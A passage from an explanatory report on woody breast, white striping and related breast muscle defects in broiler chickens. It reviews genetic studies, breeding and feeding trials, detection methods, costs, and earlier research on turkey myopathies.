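| Bailey and colleagues, 2020 | 0.41 ± 0.03 | 0.31 ± 0.01 | 0.20 ± 0.04 | 0.23 ± 0.04 |
| Alnahhas and colleagues, 2016 | – | 0.68 ± 0.06 | – | 0.33 ± 0.15 |
| Lake and colleagues, 2021 | – | – | 0.16 ± 0.11 | 0.09 ± 0.11 |

Breast size seems to matter more than overall growth. In the French lines, white striping's correlation with breast yield was twice as high as its correlation with body weight, and it had no clear correlation with the bird's share of leg or belly fat. The link with yield was just as strong within each of the two lines (0.74 and 0.62), so it did not come from analyzing them together. The Delaware team found low correlations with body weight but did not measure breast yield, so its results don't test the link with yield.

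Aviagen's own estimates of the correlation between woody breast and breast yield range from zero to 0.41. The highest is greater than the correlation of 0.24 between live weight and leg defects in the company's pedigree birds, a problem it considers serious enough to select against. The 0.41 may be less precise than the paper's standard error of 0.03 suggests. The same study put the heritability of woody breast at 0.07 with a standard error of 0.04, so it could be anywhere from about zero to 0.15. With a heritability that uncertain, the usual approximation gives the correlation a standard error of about 0.1, though 0.41 would still be clearly above zero.

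Aviagen's advice to customers omits this figure. Its handbook cites both the 2015 and the 2020 papers and gives a range of 0.092 to 0.330 for the correlations between breast yield and the myopathies. That range excludes the 0.41 for woody breast and the 0.36 for spaghetti meat, but it also excludes the values near zero from the high-yield Scottish line, so the omissions do not consistently favor the company.

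The two defects also share many of their genes. Lake and colleagues found a genetic correlation of 0.88 between woody breast and white striping, and Aviagen's 2020 estimate was 0.74. The correlations were much lower in the Scottish lines, at 0.21 and 0.35, possibly because so few of those birds had woody breast. The higher figures fit the view that both defects arise from one process of damage and repair.

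### One large gene or many small ones?

In pigs, a single mutation causes pale, soft, wet meat, and breeders who can test for such a mutation can stop using the animals that carry it. If a single mutation also caused woody breast, it would be a simple problem for breeding companies to fix.

To look for such a gene, researchers read many markers, which are places in the DNA where birds commonly differ by one letter, and test whether birds with one version have higher scores than birds with the other. Pampouille, Berri and colleagues at INRA and the breeding company Hubbard did this first, in 558 birds from the French pH lines (*Mapping QTL for white striping in relation to breast muscle yield*, 2018). They found three regions linked to white striping, on chromosomes 1, 17 and 18, but none of the links passed the stricter test that allows for searching the whole genome at once.

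Lake and colleagues used twice as many birds and about 200,000 genetic markers. They found 28 regions linked to woody breast, on five chromosomes, and six linked to white striping, all on chromosome 5. Most of the regions for both defects lay within one stretch of chromosome 5 about 8 million base pairs long. None of the regions matched the French results.

Neither study found a gene with a large effect. When the Delaware team divided the genome into windows of a million base pairs, the top window for woody breast accounted for 3.1 percent of the genetic variation, or about 1.5 percent of all the variation between birds. Nine windows together accounted for 16.7 percent of the genetic variation. The rest must come from parts of the genome with effects too small to detect in 1,193 birds. The genetic variation in white striping was slightly more concentrated, with 5.4 percent in the top window.

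However, the team conservatively estimated that its markers covered 27.5 percent of the genome well enough to reveal a nearby gene, so the search could have missed a fairly important gene in the rest. This kind of study also cannot detect a gene if every bird in the sample has the same version of it.

Part of the stretch on chromosome 5 overlaps with selective sweeps, places where nearly all birds in a line carry the same DNA because selection favored something there. Earlier work had found these sweeps in two commercial lines selected for breast muscle and feed efficiency. Selection for muscle may therefore have spread gene variants that also raise the risk of woody breast. But the stretch is long and contains many genes, so a harmful variant could have spread only because it sat next to a useful one. The Delaware team notes that its data cannot show which explanation is right.

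In the French birds, one marker on chromosome 4 affected breast yield, and its effect on white striping came close to statistical significance. This marker is near the gene for beta-sarcoglycan, a protein that helps hold a muscle fiber's outer membrane together. Mice without this protein develop a muscular dystrophy with enlarged muscles and whitish stripes. However, Pampouille and colleagues picked the gene partly because of its function, and nobody has shown that it differs between striped and unstriped chickens.

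Many of the Delaware team's candidate genes affect insulin in mammals, which the team takes as support for its comparison with type 2 diabetes. This support is weaker than the number of genes suggests, because one signal in the stretch on chromosome 5 could produce several insulin-related candidates. The insulin gene itself lies in the middle of that stretch, and some of its neighbors were included because they physically interact with it.

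### What selection for yield does to the defects

If a breeder selects for one trait, geneticists can predict the change in another from this formula:

CR = i × h(X) × h(Y) × r × s(Y)

- CR is the correlated response, the change per generation in trait Y, which the breeder ignores.
- i is the selection intensity, or how far the chosen parents exceed the average of all candidates in trait X, in standard deviations.
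- h(X) and h(Y) are the square roots of the two heritabilities.
- r is the genetic correlation between the traits.
- s(Y) is the standard deviation of trait Y among the birds.

In the formula, the selected parents exceed the average in trait X by i standard deviations. Only part of that advantage is genetic, so their breeding values for X exceed the average by i × h(X) genetic standard deviations. Their breeding values for trait Y exceed the average by r times as many genetic standard deviations. Multiplying by h(Y) × s(Y), the size of one genetic standard deviation of Y, converts the result into units of Y.

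Take an illustrative case in which X is breast yield and Y is the liability to woody breast. A breeder who uses only the best fifth of the birds for yield has an intensity of about 1.4. Let the heritabilities be 0.40 for yield and 0.10 for the liability, the genetic correlation 0.2, and the standard deviation of the liability 1. The value for yield is realistic. It equals Aviagen's 2020 estimate, and *Genetic Parameters of White Striping and Meat Quality Traits*, a study of turkeys, arrives at 0.41. The other inputs are round numbers. The square roots of the heritabilities are 0.632 and 0.316, so:

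CR = 1.4 × 0.632 × 0.316 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.056

The liability rises by about 0.056 standard deviations in a generation. If 5 percent of the birds were past the threshold before, 5.6 percent would be afterward. Nobody would notice that change from one year's flocks to the next, but a company that keeps selecting will add to it every generation.

The published estimates give very different results. The table below assumes the same intensity and selection for breast yield alone.

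| Estimates from | Rise in woody breast per generation | Rise in white striping per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Bailey and colleagues, 2015, high-yield line | 0.0005 | 0.015 |
| Bailey and colleagues, 2015, moderate-yield line | 0.020 | 0.097 |
| Bailey and colleagues, 2020 | 0.096 | 0.137 |
| Alnahhas and colleagues, 2016 | – | 0.59 |

The Aviagen figures are in standard deviations of the score, and the French figure is in standard deviations of liability. The French figure would be about 0.47 if converted to standard deviations of the score, still more than three times Aviagen's highest. Real programs would produce smaller changes because they select for many traits at once and so cannot select for yield at full intensity. Even so, the estimates imply that selecting for yield would have a negligible effect on both defects in only one of the three Aviagen lines.

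### Do low correlations clear selection for yield?

Aviagen concludes from its low correlations that selection for growth and yield "does not necessarily mean increased risk" of myopathies. A plot of breeding values in the handbook supports this, since it shows some birds with above-average yield and below-average woody breast. Aviagen can breed from those birds. It also reports a trial in which newer stock had more breast meat and less woody breast.

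The argument holds only if a breeder selects against the defects. When a breeder selects for yield and ignores them, any positive correlation raises the risk. Aviagen selected this way until 2012, when it added woody breast and white striping to its breeding goal. In 2020, Bailey and colleagues went further than the handbook and wrote that their correlations suggest past selection for weight and yield had not increased the genetic tendency to develop myopathies. But correlations of 0.20 to 0.41 between woody breast and those two traits suggest that it had.

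Even a genetic correlation of zero would not rule out that past selection for breast yield raised the risk of woody breast, because the correlation only describes differences among the birds alive now. Suppose a gene variant increases both breast muscle and the risk of woody breast. Its contribution to the variation within a line is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the variant's share of all copies of the gene. This product is 0.25 when the share is 50 percent, falls below 0.05 at 95 percent, and reaches zero at 100 percent. At that point the variant adds nothing to the correlation between yield and woody breast, but every bird carries two copies, up from an average of one, so the whole line has a higher risk than before.

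Lake and colleagues found no region linked to body weight, although its heritability was 0.40, and suggested that decades of selection had left every bird with the same versions of the most important growth genes. The Scottish lines fit this pattern, since the correlations between yield and the defects were closest to zero in the line that Aviagen had selected for high yield. The Tennessee line does not fit, because it also has a high yield but had the highest correlations of the company's lines. Aviagen's selection against the defects may explain this. Selecting for yield and against woody breast at the same time spreads the gene versions that improve both traits until nearly every bird has them. Most of the remaining variation then comes from versions that improve one trait and worsen the other, which strengthens the correlation between yield and the defect.

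A better test of past selection is to compare populations with different histories, and the 2015 paper contains such a comparison:

| | High-yield line | Moderate-yield line |
|---|---|---|
| Breast yield | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| Weight at slaughter | 2.47 kg | 2.39 kg |
| Woody breast | 3.19% | 0.16% |
| White striping | 49.6% | 14.5% |
| Deep pectoral myopathy | 6.96% | 0.41% |

The two lines hatched in the same hatchery and grew up on the same farms. At almost the same weight, the line with the larger breast had 20 times as much woody breast and more than three times as much white striping. If liability varies equally within both lines, the average bird in the high-yield line is about one standard deviation closer to the threshold for each defect, which is a large difference.

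Bailey and colleagues accepted in 2015 that this contrast could indicate a role for breast yield, but they concluded that selection for yield was not the driving force, because the two lines had similar heritabilities and correlations. That conclusion does not follow, because two lines can have the same heritability and very different averages.

This comparison also has weaknesses. The high-yield birds were a week older at slaughter, which gave the defects more time to develop. Because the comparison covered only two lines, any other genetic difference between them could also be responsible. But other evidence also suggests a link between the defects and breast yield. Researchers have found less woody breast in an unselected breed than in modern broilers, and selecting for a large breast thickened the muscle fibers within five generations.

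### Does low heritability point to the environment?

Aviagen also argues from the variation that additive genetic differences do not explain, which in the 2020 study was 90 percent for woody breast and about 72 percent for white striping. The company concludes that non-genetic factors such as feed and management matter much more than genes, and that changing them is the best way to reduce the defects quickly.

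The residual leaves out most of the effect of management because the geneticists first removed the average differences between pens and between weeks of hatching. A hot week, a poor batch of feed or a badly ventilated pen affects all the birds exposed to it, so this adjustment removed most of its effect. The remaining differences were between birds that hatched in the same week and lived in the same pen. Some of these come from the environment, as when one chick finds the feeder sooner than another. Others come from combinations of genes that parents do not pass on predictably, from grading errors, and from chance in where the first fibers die. Better management might greatly reduce the defects, but measuring the reduction would require experiments that change management.

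Heritability and residual variance describe differences among birds within one population, so neither can explain why the defects became common in populations decades later.

Some of the rise was probably environmental. Processors wanted heavier birds for deboning, so farmers kept them longer, and heavier birds have more striping. The effect of the environment also depends on the bird's genes. Modern feed increased growth far more in the broiler of 2001 than in the chicken of 1957, and the same may be true of its effect on muscle damage. A farm practice that damages the breast muscle of a modern broiler could be harmless to a bird with half as much breast meat.

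Aviagen has reported that its average breeding value for woody breast fell from 2011 to 2019 while that for yield rose, but the company was selecting against the defect for nearly all of that time. To learn how selection for yield affected woody breast before then, researchers could raise preserved strains from different decades alongside current broilers, slaughter some birds from each strain at the same age and others at the same weight, and have graders who do not know the strain score every fillet.

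## Can the defects be bred, fed or managed away?

Giving a broiler less feed slows its growth without changing its genes. Feed restriction is therefore the clearest experimental test of whether fast growth contributes to the defects, and it is also a possible remedy.

### Less feed

Meloche, Fancher and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of quantitative nutrient allocation on myopathies of the Pectoralis major muscles*, ran such a test as part of a doctoral project shared by Auburn University and Aviagen. They put 700 male Ross 708 chicks in 28 pens and gave them all the same diets. Birds in seven pens ate as much as they wanted. The other pens received 95, 90 or 85 percent of that amount, with seven pens at each level. At three ages, the team killed four birds per pen, or about 28 per group, and scored one fillet from each as 0 (normal), 1 (mild) or 2 (severe). Aviagen's handbook gives the average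 scores:

| Feed allowed | Woody breast, day 33 | Woody breast, day 43 | Woody breast, day 50 | White striping, day 43 | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0.643 | 1.593 | 0.702 | 1.851 | 3.75 kg |
| 95% | 0.107 | 0.536 | 0.393 | 1.321 | 3.58 kg |
| 90% | 0.143 | 0.107 | 0.143 | 1.000 | 3.52 kg |
| 85% | 0.107 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.964 | 3.35 kg |

(The handbook's table labels the lowest level 80 percent, but the paper's abstract gives 85.)

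Cutting feed by 5 percent lowered the woody breast score at 43 days by two-thirds, and the birds finished 4.5 percent lighter. With a 10 percent cut, the score was 0.107, which is what 28 birds would average if three had mild cases and the rest had none. White striping also declined, but by less. Fewer of the birds on restricted feed died.

How fast the birds grew seems to affect woody breast, as well as how large they became. Lighter birds tend to have less of it, but final weight cannot explain the difference between these groups. The most restricted birds scored 0.143 at day 50, when they weighed 3.35 kg, while the unrestricted birds already scored 0.643 at day 33, when they must have been much lighter.

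The size of the effect is less certain. The unrestricted group's score fell by more than half between day 43 and day 50. That drop is hard to attribute to chance, and the muscles probably didn't recover. The graders may have been stricter on one day than the other. Comparisons between groups on the same day would still be fair, but at day 50 the 5 percent cut reduced the score by 44 percent instead of two-thirds.

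Aviagen's own trial had the same result at a lower level of disease. At 49 days, the woody breast score was 0.23 with unlimited feed, 0.13 at 95 percent of that amount and 0.10 at 90 percent. The birds on 95 percent took 46.4 days to reach 3.35 kg, against 43.6 days for unrestricted birds, and ate about 7 percent more feed per kilogram of growth. Meloche and colleagues' birds did not need more feed per kilogram once the figures were adjusted to the same weight.

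Short feed restrictions have worked less well. In a 2015 trial by Trocino and colleagues, which Aviagen describes, broilers received 80 percent of their normal intake from day 13 to day 21. At 46 days they had more white striping than unrestricted birds and just as much woody breast. A likely reason is that the birds grew unusually fast once they had full feed again. Aviagen has seen something similar on farms that remove part of a flock early. The remaining birds have more room and feed, and those that then gain more than 120 grams a day have a higher risk of both defects.

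Restricting feed in the first days of life may be harmful, because satellite cells multiply fastest then. Aviagen recommends that chicks at least quadruple their weight in the first week, and its field data link poor early growth to more woody breast. Its trial evidence is weaker than its handbook suggests. Birds restricted only until day 11 scored 0.27 for woody breast, compared with 0.23 for unrestricted birds, but they scored lower for white striping. The handbook cites this trial in one section as showing no effect and in others as showing that early restriction makes the defects worse.

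### Less lysine

Most farms cannot ration feed precisely, so Meloche, Fancher and colleagues tried to slow growth by changing the diet. For *Effects of reduced dietary energy and amino acid density* (2018), they kept male broilers in 63 pens and gave some of them feed lower in energy and amino acids, the building blocks of protein. Meloche explains in *Nutritional strategies for mitigating wooden breast and white striping myopathies* (2017) that the birds ate more, which canceled out the difference. When the researchers diluted only the feed for days 8 to 14, severe woody breast at 35 days affected 33 to 35 percent of birds instead of 18 percent.

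The team then reduced a single amino acid, lysine. Breast muscle needs a lot of it and feathers need little, so a shortage slows muscle growth without leaving the bird poorly feathered. According to Aviagen, chickens do not notice the shortage or eat more to make up for it. Feed mills already add lysine separately, so they can easily add less.

| Cut in lysine | Age at slaughter | Severe woody breast | Live weight | Breast yield |
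|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 41 days | 58.6% → 19.7% | 3.03 → 2.85 kg | 25.2% → 23.7% |
| 25% | 43 days | 50.0% → 21.7% | 3.54 → 3.48 kg | Not given |
| 25% | 48 days | 36.6% → 20.8% | 3.59 → 3.54 kg | 27.3% → 26.3% |
| 15% | 61 days | 39.3% → 18.8% | 4.55 → 4.46 kg | 28.6% → 28.0% |
| 15%, commercial males | 58 days | 11.6% → 6.4% | 4.47 → 4.52 kg | 28.7% → 28.4% |

The cuts lasted only part of each bird's life. They ran from day 15 to day 25 in the two 25 percent trials that ended at 41 and 43 days, and from day 15 to day 32 in the commercial trial. The handbook and Meloche's thesis give different ages for the other two trials.

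A 25 percent cut clearly reduces severe woody breast, but it also reduces the amount of meat. In the 41-day trial, the birds were 6 percent lighter and the breast was a smaller share of their weight, so each bird produced 11 to 12 percent less breast meat. The 15 percent cut looks like a much better trade-off. In the commercial trial, which Aviagen ran with a customer, severe woody breast in males fell by nearly half, and the amount of breast meat per bird was almost unchanged. The females did not benefit, because only 0.4 percent of them had severe woody breast in either group.

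Other trials have been less successful. Dozier, one of Meloche's co-authors, and colleagues at Auburn later tested diets with various levels of lysine, vitamin C, phytase and potassium. None of the diets changed the frequency or severity of either defect, according to Zootecnica International's *Research examines different dietary treatments for woody breast*. Hoque and colleagues cite another study in which lysine also made no difference, but the two levels tested differed by only about 7 percent, which may be too little to slow growth. In another study they cite, much larger lysine cuts reduced both defects but harmed growth and breast yield.

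*Nutritional and feeding strategies for controlling breast muscle myopathy occurrence* (Trocino, Xiccato and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 60 feeding studies. Myopathies declined in 58 percent of the studies that reduced amino acids, in 50 percent of those that restricted feed, and in about 27 percent of those that changed energy and protein together. These percentages weight all studies equally, regardless of size or quality, so they are only a rough guide. They suggest that slowing growth reduces myopathies under some conditions and that the timing matters.

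### Two years of selection

Aviagen has also tested whether breeding reduces woody breast. It skipped a tier of the breeding pyramid by mating great-grandparent stock to produce parent birds directly. The resulting "high-generation" Ross 708 broilers had about two years more selection behind them than the Ross 708 farmers were then buying. Aviagen raised both kinds side by side in separate pens, in four consecutive hatches, and examined a sample of each after slaughter.

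| | Hatch 1 | Hatch 2 | Hatch 3 | Hatch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woody breast, commercial birds | 6.6% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 7.1% |
| Woody breast, high-generation birds | 5.7% | 7.1% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| Breast yield, commercial birds | 33.0% | 33.1% | 31.5% | 31.4% |
| Breast yield, high-generation birds | 33.1% | 33.9% | 32.3% | 32.8% |

On average, woody breast affected 6.0 percent of the newer birds, down from 7.3 percent, a relative drop of 18.4 percent. Average breast yield rose by about 0.8 percentage points, a relative gain of 2.4 percent.

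The difference in woody breast is in the same direction in all four hatches. If each hatch counts as one comparison, a difference this consistent would arise by chance about 6 times in 1,000. The gain in yield is less certain, since it would arise by chance about 6 times in 100. Aviagen reports stronger statistics for both (p < 0.001 and p < 0.03), but its description of the trial omits the number of birds, their age and weight at slaughter, and whether the graders knew which birds were which. If the newer birds were lighter, for example, some of the improvement would be due to their weight rather than to selection against woody breast.

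Another problem is that all the high-generation eggs came from a single parent flock, while the commercial eggs came from ordinary field flocks of similar age where possible. Anything unusual about that one flock, such as its health, would have affected all four hatches. The company that published the result also sells the birds. An independent repeat with several parent flocks of each kind would be much more convincing.

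Aviagen argues that the trial "displaces the theory" that higher breast yield directly increases woody breast. The trial cannot rule out that theory, because the company was also selecting against woody breast. It does support the claim that a breeder can raise breast yield and reduce woody breast at the same time.

Progress is slow, however. If woody breast kept falling by 18.4 percent every two years, it would take about seven years to halve and about 20 years to fall from 7.3 percent of birds to 1 percent. In *Strategies and opportunities to control breast myopathies*, Bailey (2023), who works for Aviagen, also regards selection as a long-term strategy and expects faster results from feed and management.

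### Slower-growing strains

Farmers could buy slower-growing birds now. Compassion in Food Business' *Current meat quality issues for broiler chickens* describes fast-growing breeds with large breasts as more prone to the defects than slower-growing breeds. The size of the difference depends partly on when the birds are slaughtered.

A slower-growing strain has an advantage when birds are compared at the same age and a disadvantage when they are compared at the same weight. Suppose a conventional broiler gains 60 grams a day and a slower-growing cross gains 50. At 42 days, they weigh about 2.5 and 2.1 kg, so if the slower bird has less woody breast, its lower weight may be part of the reason. If both are instead slaughtered at 2.5 kg, the slower bird is about 50 days old, and its muscle has had eight more days to develop damage.

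Comparing strains at equal weight is usually more useful to a farmer, whose customer orders birds of a certain size. Comparing them at equal age is more useful for studying how quickly the damage develops. Neither comparison is quite fair to a processor that mainly sells breast fillets, because slower-growing strains usually have smaller breasts, so the processor would need heavier birds or more of them to supply the same amount of breast meat.

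In Meloche and colleagues' feeding trial, the restricted birds were older than the unrestricted birds when they reached a given weight, but they still had less woody breast. This suggests that the benefit of slower growth can outweigh the effect of the extra days. But all the birds had the same genetics, so the result may not apply to a different strain.

Surveys of commercial flocks cannot isolate the effect of strain, because farms send different strains to slaughter at different ages and weights. In the European survey by Bourin's team, slower-growing indoor birds had more woody breast overall than heavy Ross 308 birds, but fewer severe cases. A slower-growing strain may therefore give a processor fewer severely affected fillets but still many mildly affected ones.

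### Additives, incubation and the barn

Many companies sell feed additives that might protect muscle. Positive results are common, but few have held up in repeated trials.

| Treatment | Trials with less woody breast | Trials with little or no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Guanidinoacetic acid, from which the bird makes creatine, an energy reserve in muscle | Two Aviagen field trials in Europe, with 17–31% fewer cases of woody breast and white striping | An Aviagen trial in the United States (slight improvement at 49 days, none at 56) |
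| High doses of phytase, an enzyme that releases phosphorus from plants | An Aviagen trial in Britain (score 0.28 instead of 0.63); Greene and colleagues | An Aviagen trial in the United States |
| Antioxidants | An Aviagen trial with spoiled oil, at 49 days (severe cases 15–18% instead of 29%) | The same trial at 62 days |
| Vaccine against coccidiosis, a gut infection, instead of drugs in the feed | First Aviagen trial (score 0.76 instead of 0.97–1.50) | Second Aviagen trial |
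| A commercial mix of betaine, vitamin C and a plant compound | Claims in its marketing | An Aviagen trial (score 1.66 instead of 1.69) |

Guanidinoacetic acid has the best record. Trocino and colleagues found that it reduced myopathies in four of five studies. It may help most in birds fed all-plant diets, which contain no creatine. The European field trials are encouraging because they took place on working farms, but they covered only four farms with two houses each. A difference between two houses can easily come from ventilation or the chicks' parent flock.

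The evidence for phytase is more mixed. At high doses, phytase also releases inositol, which may protect muscle cells from oxidation. In the successful Aviagen trial, 3,000 units per kilogram more than halved the score, but 1,500 units did no better than the ordinary dose of 500. Greene and colleagues' study had a co-author from AB Vista, which supplied the phytase, so a repeat without the company's involvement would be useful.

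Aviagen deliberately oxidized the soy oil in the feed for the antioxidant trial, so the result mainly shows that antioxidants can help birds that eat oxidized fat. Vitamin E has generally not helped birds on ordinary feed. Hoque and colleagues report no significant effect in several studies with doses of up to 400 units per kilogram, although one team found less woody breast when it combined vitamin E with omega-3 fats.

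The coccidiosis vaccine shows why a single trial is not enough. In the first trial, vaccinated birds grew more slowly after day 15 than birds on some of the drugs, and they had less woody breast. In the second, the vaccine barely slowed growth and the benefit disappeared. If slower growth explains the first result, the vaccine offered no protection beyond slowing growth.

Treating eggs before they hatch has had little success so far. In small incubators, researchers have increased later breast growth with green light or short periods of heat, possibly by increasing the number of satellite cells. Extra satellite cells might also improve muscle repair, but those experiments did not test this. Both methods had little effect on any of the myopathies when Aviagen tried them in larger incubators. Another team injected eggs with nicotinamide riboside, a form of vitamin B3. According to *Effects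 of nicotinamide riboside in ovo feeding on high-yield broiler performance*, the birds' breasts were up to 44 grams heavier, but their scores for woody breast and white striping did not change. Producing more meat without more damage would still be useful.

The evidence for changing barn conditions is even weaker. Aviagen recommends cooler houses because some producers have reported less woody breast in them. Yet in its own Dutch trial, birds kept at a constant 25°C after day 12 had no more myopathies than birds whose house cooled to 19°C. The company also advises keeping carbon dioxide below 3,000 parts per million, but cites no published study that links higher levels to the defects. In unpublished work, researchers in Helsinki reported less woody breast in birds kept on soft exercise mats than in birds on wood shavings, perhaps because a hard floor presses on the breast and restricts its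 blood supply. Farms are unlikely to cover barn floors with these mats.

### Finding affected birds and fillets

Detecting the defects helps breeders choose parents and processors sort meat, but it does not prevent muscle damage. Most people still check by hand, and the result depends on the worker's training, motivation and fatigue, according to WATTAgNet.

Live birds are harder to assess. Breeders combine carcass records from a breeding candidate's relatives with indirect measurements of the candidate itself. Derek Emmerson of Aviagen told WATTAgNet that this is a very accurate way to find birds that are developing woody breast, but he gave no error rate. The company also looks at the heart and lungs. In its breeding records, birds with more oxygen in their blood have a lower risk of woody breast, which fits the oxygen explanation. The Delaware team's blood test is another possibility,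 but it is still unproven for mild cases.

Several machines could replace the worker's hand on the processing line:

- Near-infrared sensors shine light into the fillet and estimate its protein content and how tightly it holds water. Hoque and colleagues consider this one of the most promising methods, but the reading varies with the layer of muscle the light reaches.
- Cameras record the shape and surface of the fillet, and software classifies it. Combining cameras with near-infrared light might work better than either alone.
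- Electrical sensors measure how the fillet resists a weak current. Researchers at Auburn have developed this method for woody breast.

Hoque and colleagues' 2026 review gives no accuracy figures for these methods, so it offers no basis for ranking them. Accuracy alone would also be a poor measure of a machine's usefulness. Suppose 5 percent of fillets are bad enough to downgrade, and a machine correctly classifies 90 percent of the bad fillets and 90 percent of the good ones. Out of 1,000 fillets, it would catch 45 of the 50 bad ones but also reject 95 good ones, so about two-thirds of the rejected fillets would be fine. A plant would need either a much lower rate of false alarms or a worker to check the rejects.

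Better sorting can also save some of the meat. According to WATTAgNet, woody breast often spares the side of the fillet next to the bone, so a processor can cut that part off and sell it separately.

### What the remedies cost

The cheapest remedy with reasonable support is a 15 percent cut in dietary lysine during the middle of the bird's life. It seems to reduce meat yield only slightly if the birds have time to catch up before slaughter. The larger cut is probably not worthwhile for birds slaughtered young. A plant that downgrades 5 percent of its fillets would lose money by giving up 11 percent of its breast meat to prevent the downgrades, even if the downgraded fillets were worthless.

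Restricting feed by 5 percent either reduces the bird's weight by 4.5 percent or keeps it in the barn about three more days, and it requires equipment to ration feed. A slower-growing strain needs more time, about 20 percent in the example above, to reach the same weight, so a farmer can raise fewer flocks a year. Selective breeding adds no work on the farm, but a breeder that selects for one more trait makes slower progress on the others.

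These costs help explain why a remedy that works in a trial may never become common. A producer compares them with the loss from downgraded meat, which is small on many farms. If woody breast is painful, this comparison leaves out the bird's suffering.

### Has woody breast become less common?

There is no good evidence for or against a decline in the defects on farms. In 2026, Hoque and colleagues still wrote of an "increasing prevalence", but the woody breast rates they cite come from separate studies published between 2016 and 2022. Those studies differ in country, bird size and grading, so they cannot show a trend.

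Aviagen began selecting against woody breast in 2012, and improvements take about four years to reach farms. If woody breast had then fallen at the rate in the company's trial, it would have been about 45 percent less common in 2022 than in 2016, all else being equal. Severe cases made up 18 percent of fillets in an Italian survey from 2017 and 2018, and about a third less, 11.8 percent, among heavy indoor Ross 308 in the European survey of 2022 and 2023. But the rate was already 11.8 percent in the Canadian survey of 2019 and 2020, which covered lighter birds, and the different grading scales alone could produce or hide a change of this size.

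Heavier slaughter weights could also have canceled out the genetic progress. Processors could check this in their own records, since many have sorted fillets every working day for years. They would need to compare birds of the same weight and account for any changes in how strictly workers sort.

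## Did anyone see the defects coming?

Researchers warned about muscle damage in fast-growing poultry at least two decades before woody breast became common. Some named the breast muscle and proposed a shortage of oxygen as the cause, an explanation that still has strong experimental support. But none of the warnings described here predicted that hard or striped fillets would become common by a given date, and the most detailed ones concerned turkeys.

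### The muscle that died in its compartment

The first sign that breeding for large breasts could damage them was deep pectoral myopathy, in which the inner breast muscle dies. *Degenerative myopathy of the deep pectoral muscle in the turkey* (1975) dates the first observation to 1967. The defect was more common in white turkeys than in Broad Breasted Bronze turkeys. It was rare in birds under 24 weeks old, so it mainly affected breeding stock.

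Researchers later reported deep pectoral myopathy (DPM) in chickens, in adult breeding hens in 1975 and in broilers in 1980, according to the Polish review *Miopatia mięśni piersiowych typu DPM u kurcząt brojlerów* (2014). *Occurrence and characteristics of chicken breast muscles with DPM symptoms* (Kijowski, Kupińska and colleagues, 2009) described cases in Polish broilers slaughtered at six to seven weeks, and said the number was growing as breeders selected more intensively for heavy breasts.

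The inner muscle lies in a hollow of the breastbone, separated from the outer muscle by a tough sheath that hardly stretches. When the bird flaps its wings, the inner muscle swells. The bone and sheath leave it no room to expand, so the pressure squeezes the arteries that supply it, and the middle of the muscle dies. The equivalent injury in people, called compartment syndrome, can damage the leg muscles of someone who marches a long way without training.

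*Developmental and Maturational Aspects of Inherited Avian Myopathies* (Wilson, 1990) describes experiments in which broilers briefly flapped their wings. Within 15 minutes the muscle was pale, swollen and tense, and within an hour it had begun to degenerate.

In *Exercise-induced deep pectoral myopathy in broiler fowls and turkeys*, Martindale, Siller and Wight (1978) found that two brief episodes of wing beating killed muscle in all 5 turkeys, 73 percent of caged broiler breeder hens and 40 percent of those kept in pens. None of the 6 lightweight laying fowls had any damage. If layers were as susceptible as the penned broiler hens, the chance of all six escaping damage would be only about 5 percent. Siller's group also reported in 1979 that cutting the sheath open prevented the disease in chickens, which is strong evidence that the tight compartment causes it.

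Harper and colleagues tested the role of genes in 1983. They had bred a strain of turkeys with a high rate of the defect, and they forced 20-week-old birds to flap for about 40 seconds. These are the results that Wilson gives, with males and females combined:

| Turkeys | Forced to flap | Birds | With muscle damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible strain | No | 11 | 1 |
| Susceptible strain | Yes | 33 | 28 |
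| Susceptible strain crossed with another strain | Yes | 32 | 1 |

In most birds, the defect developed only if they had the genes for it and flapped their wings. A flock that rarely flapped could therefore have a serious genetic weakness without anyone noticing.

In 1985, the pathologist W. G. Siller called the disease a "penalty of successful selection". He concluded that it was man-made because wild turkeys and older, less intensely selected commercial strains apparently did not get it. Wild turkeys differ from farmed ones in many other ways, but the experiments with layers and crosses support his conclusion.

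Siller was explaining an existing defect, not predicting a new one. His explanation does not apply to woody breast, because the outer muscle has only skin over it and can bulge when it swells, and because woody breast begins in scattered fibers. His general point that a muscle bred for size can lose its blood supply does apply.

The industry then brought the disease under control. *Pathology of Turkey Skeletal Muscle* (Sosnicki and Wilson, 1991) reported that earlier slaughter and selection against the disease had dramatically reduced it. *Muscle Abnormalities and Meat Quality Consequences in Modern Turkey Hybrids* (Zampiga, Soglia and colleagues, 2020) reports that it now occurs only sporadically in commercial turkeys and broilers, although about 7 percent of the birds in one of Aviagen's purebred lines had it. A breeder in the 1990s could have learned from this either that selection for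 breast meat damages muscle or that selection can repair the damage.

### Turkeys that outgrew their blood supply

Wilson himself studied focal myopathy, a turkey disease in which small, scattered groups of muscle fibers die. It resembles woody breast much more closely than deep pectoral myopathy does. His laboratory at the University of California, Davis, worked with Nicholas Turkey Breeding Farms to test whether rapid growth increases muscle damage. They compared three lines selected for fast growth with one unselected line, examined the muscles under a microscope, and measured blood levels of creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks from injured muscle.

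Faster-growing birds had more damage and higher enzyme levels in their blood. At 12 weeks, the outer breast muscle of the unselected turkeys had closely packed fibers with angular outlines. In a fast-growing line, some fibers were round and opaque, others were degenerating, and wide gaps separated them.

Sosnicki and Wilson later published a line fitted to the enzyme readings from birds 12 to 16 weeks old:

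creatine kinase (in thousands of units) = 0.932 × body weight in kg − 3.54

By this formula, the enzyme reading rises about fivefold, from 1.12 to 5.78, when a turkey's weight doubles from 5 kg to 10 kg. A larger muscle leaks more enzyme even if it is healthy, but a larger bird also has more blood to dilute it, so size alone is unlikely to explain the increase. The correlation of 0.97 is so high partly because each point is a group average. The heavier groups also included older birds, so the formula cannot separate the effects of growth rate, weight and age.

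Wilson suggested that breeders had created muscles that "outgrow their life-support systems". He set out a possible sequence of events for turkeys, and parts of it fit what researchers later found in broilers:

| Wilson's scenario for turkeys | Later findings in broilers |
|---|---|
| Muscle fibers outgrow their connective tissue and blood supply | Broilers with larger breasts have thicker fibers, and capillaries do not keep pace |
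| Crowded birds get little exercise, and the stress of catching them for slaughter cuts off blood to small areas | Fibers begin to die at about two weeks of age, long before anyone catches the birds |
| The meat has little connective tissue and loses its normal texture | Woody breast contains extra collagen and is hard, although spaghetti meat does fall apart |

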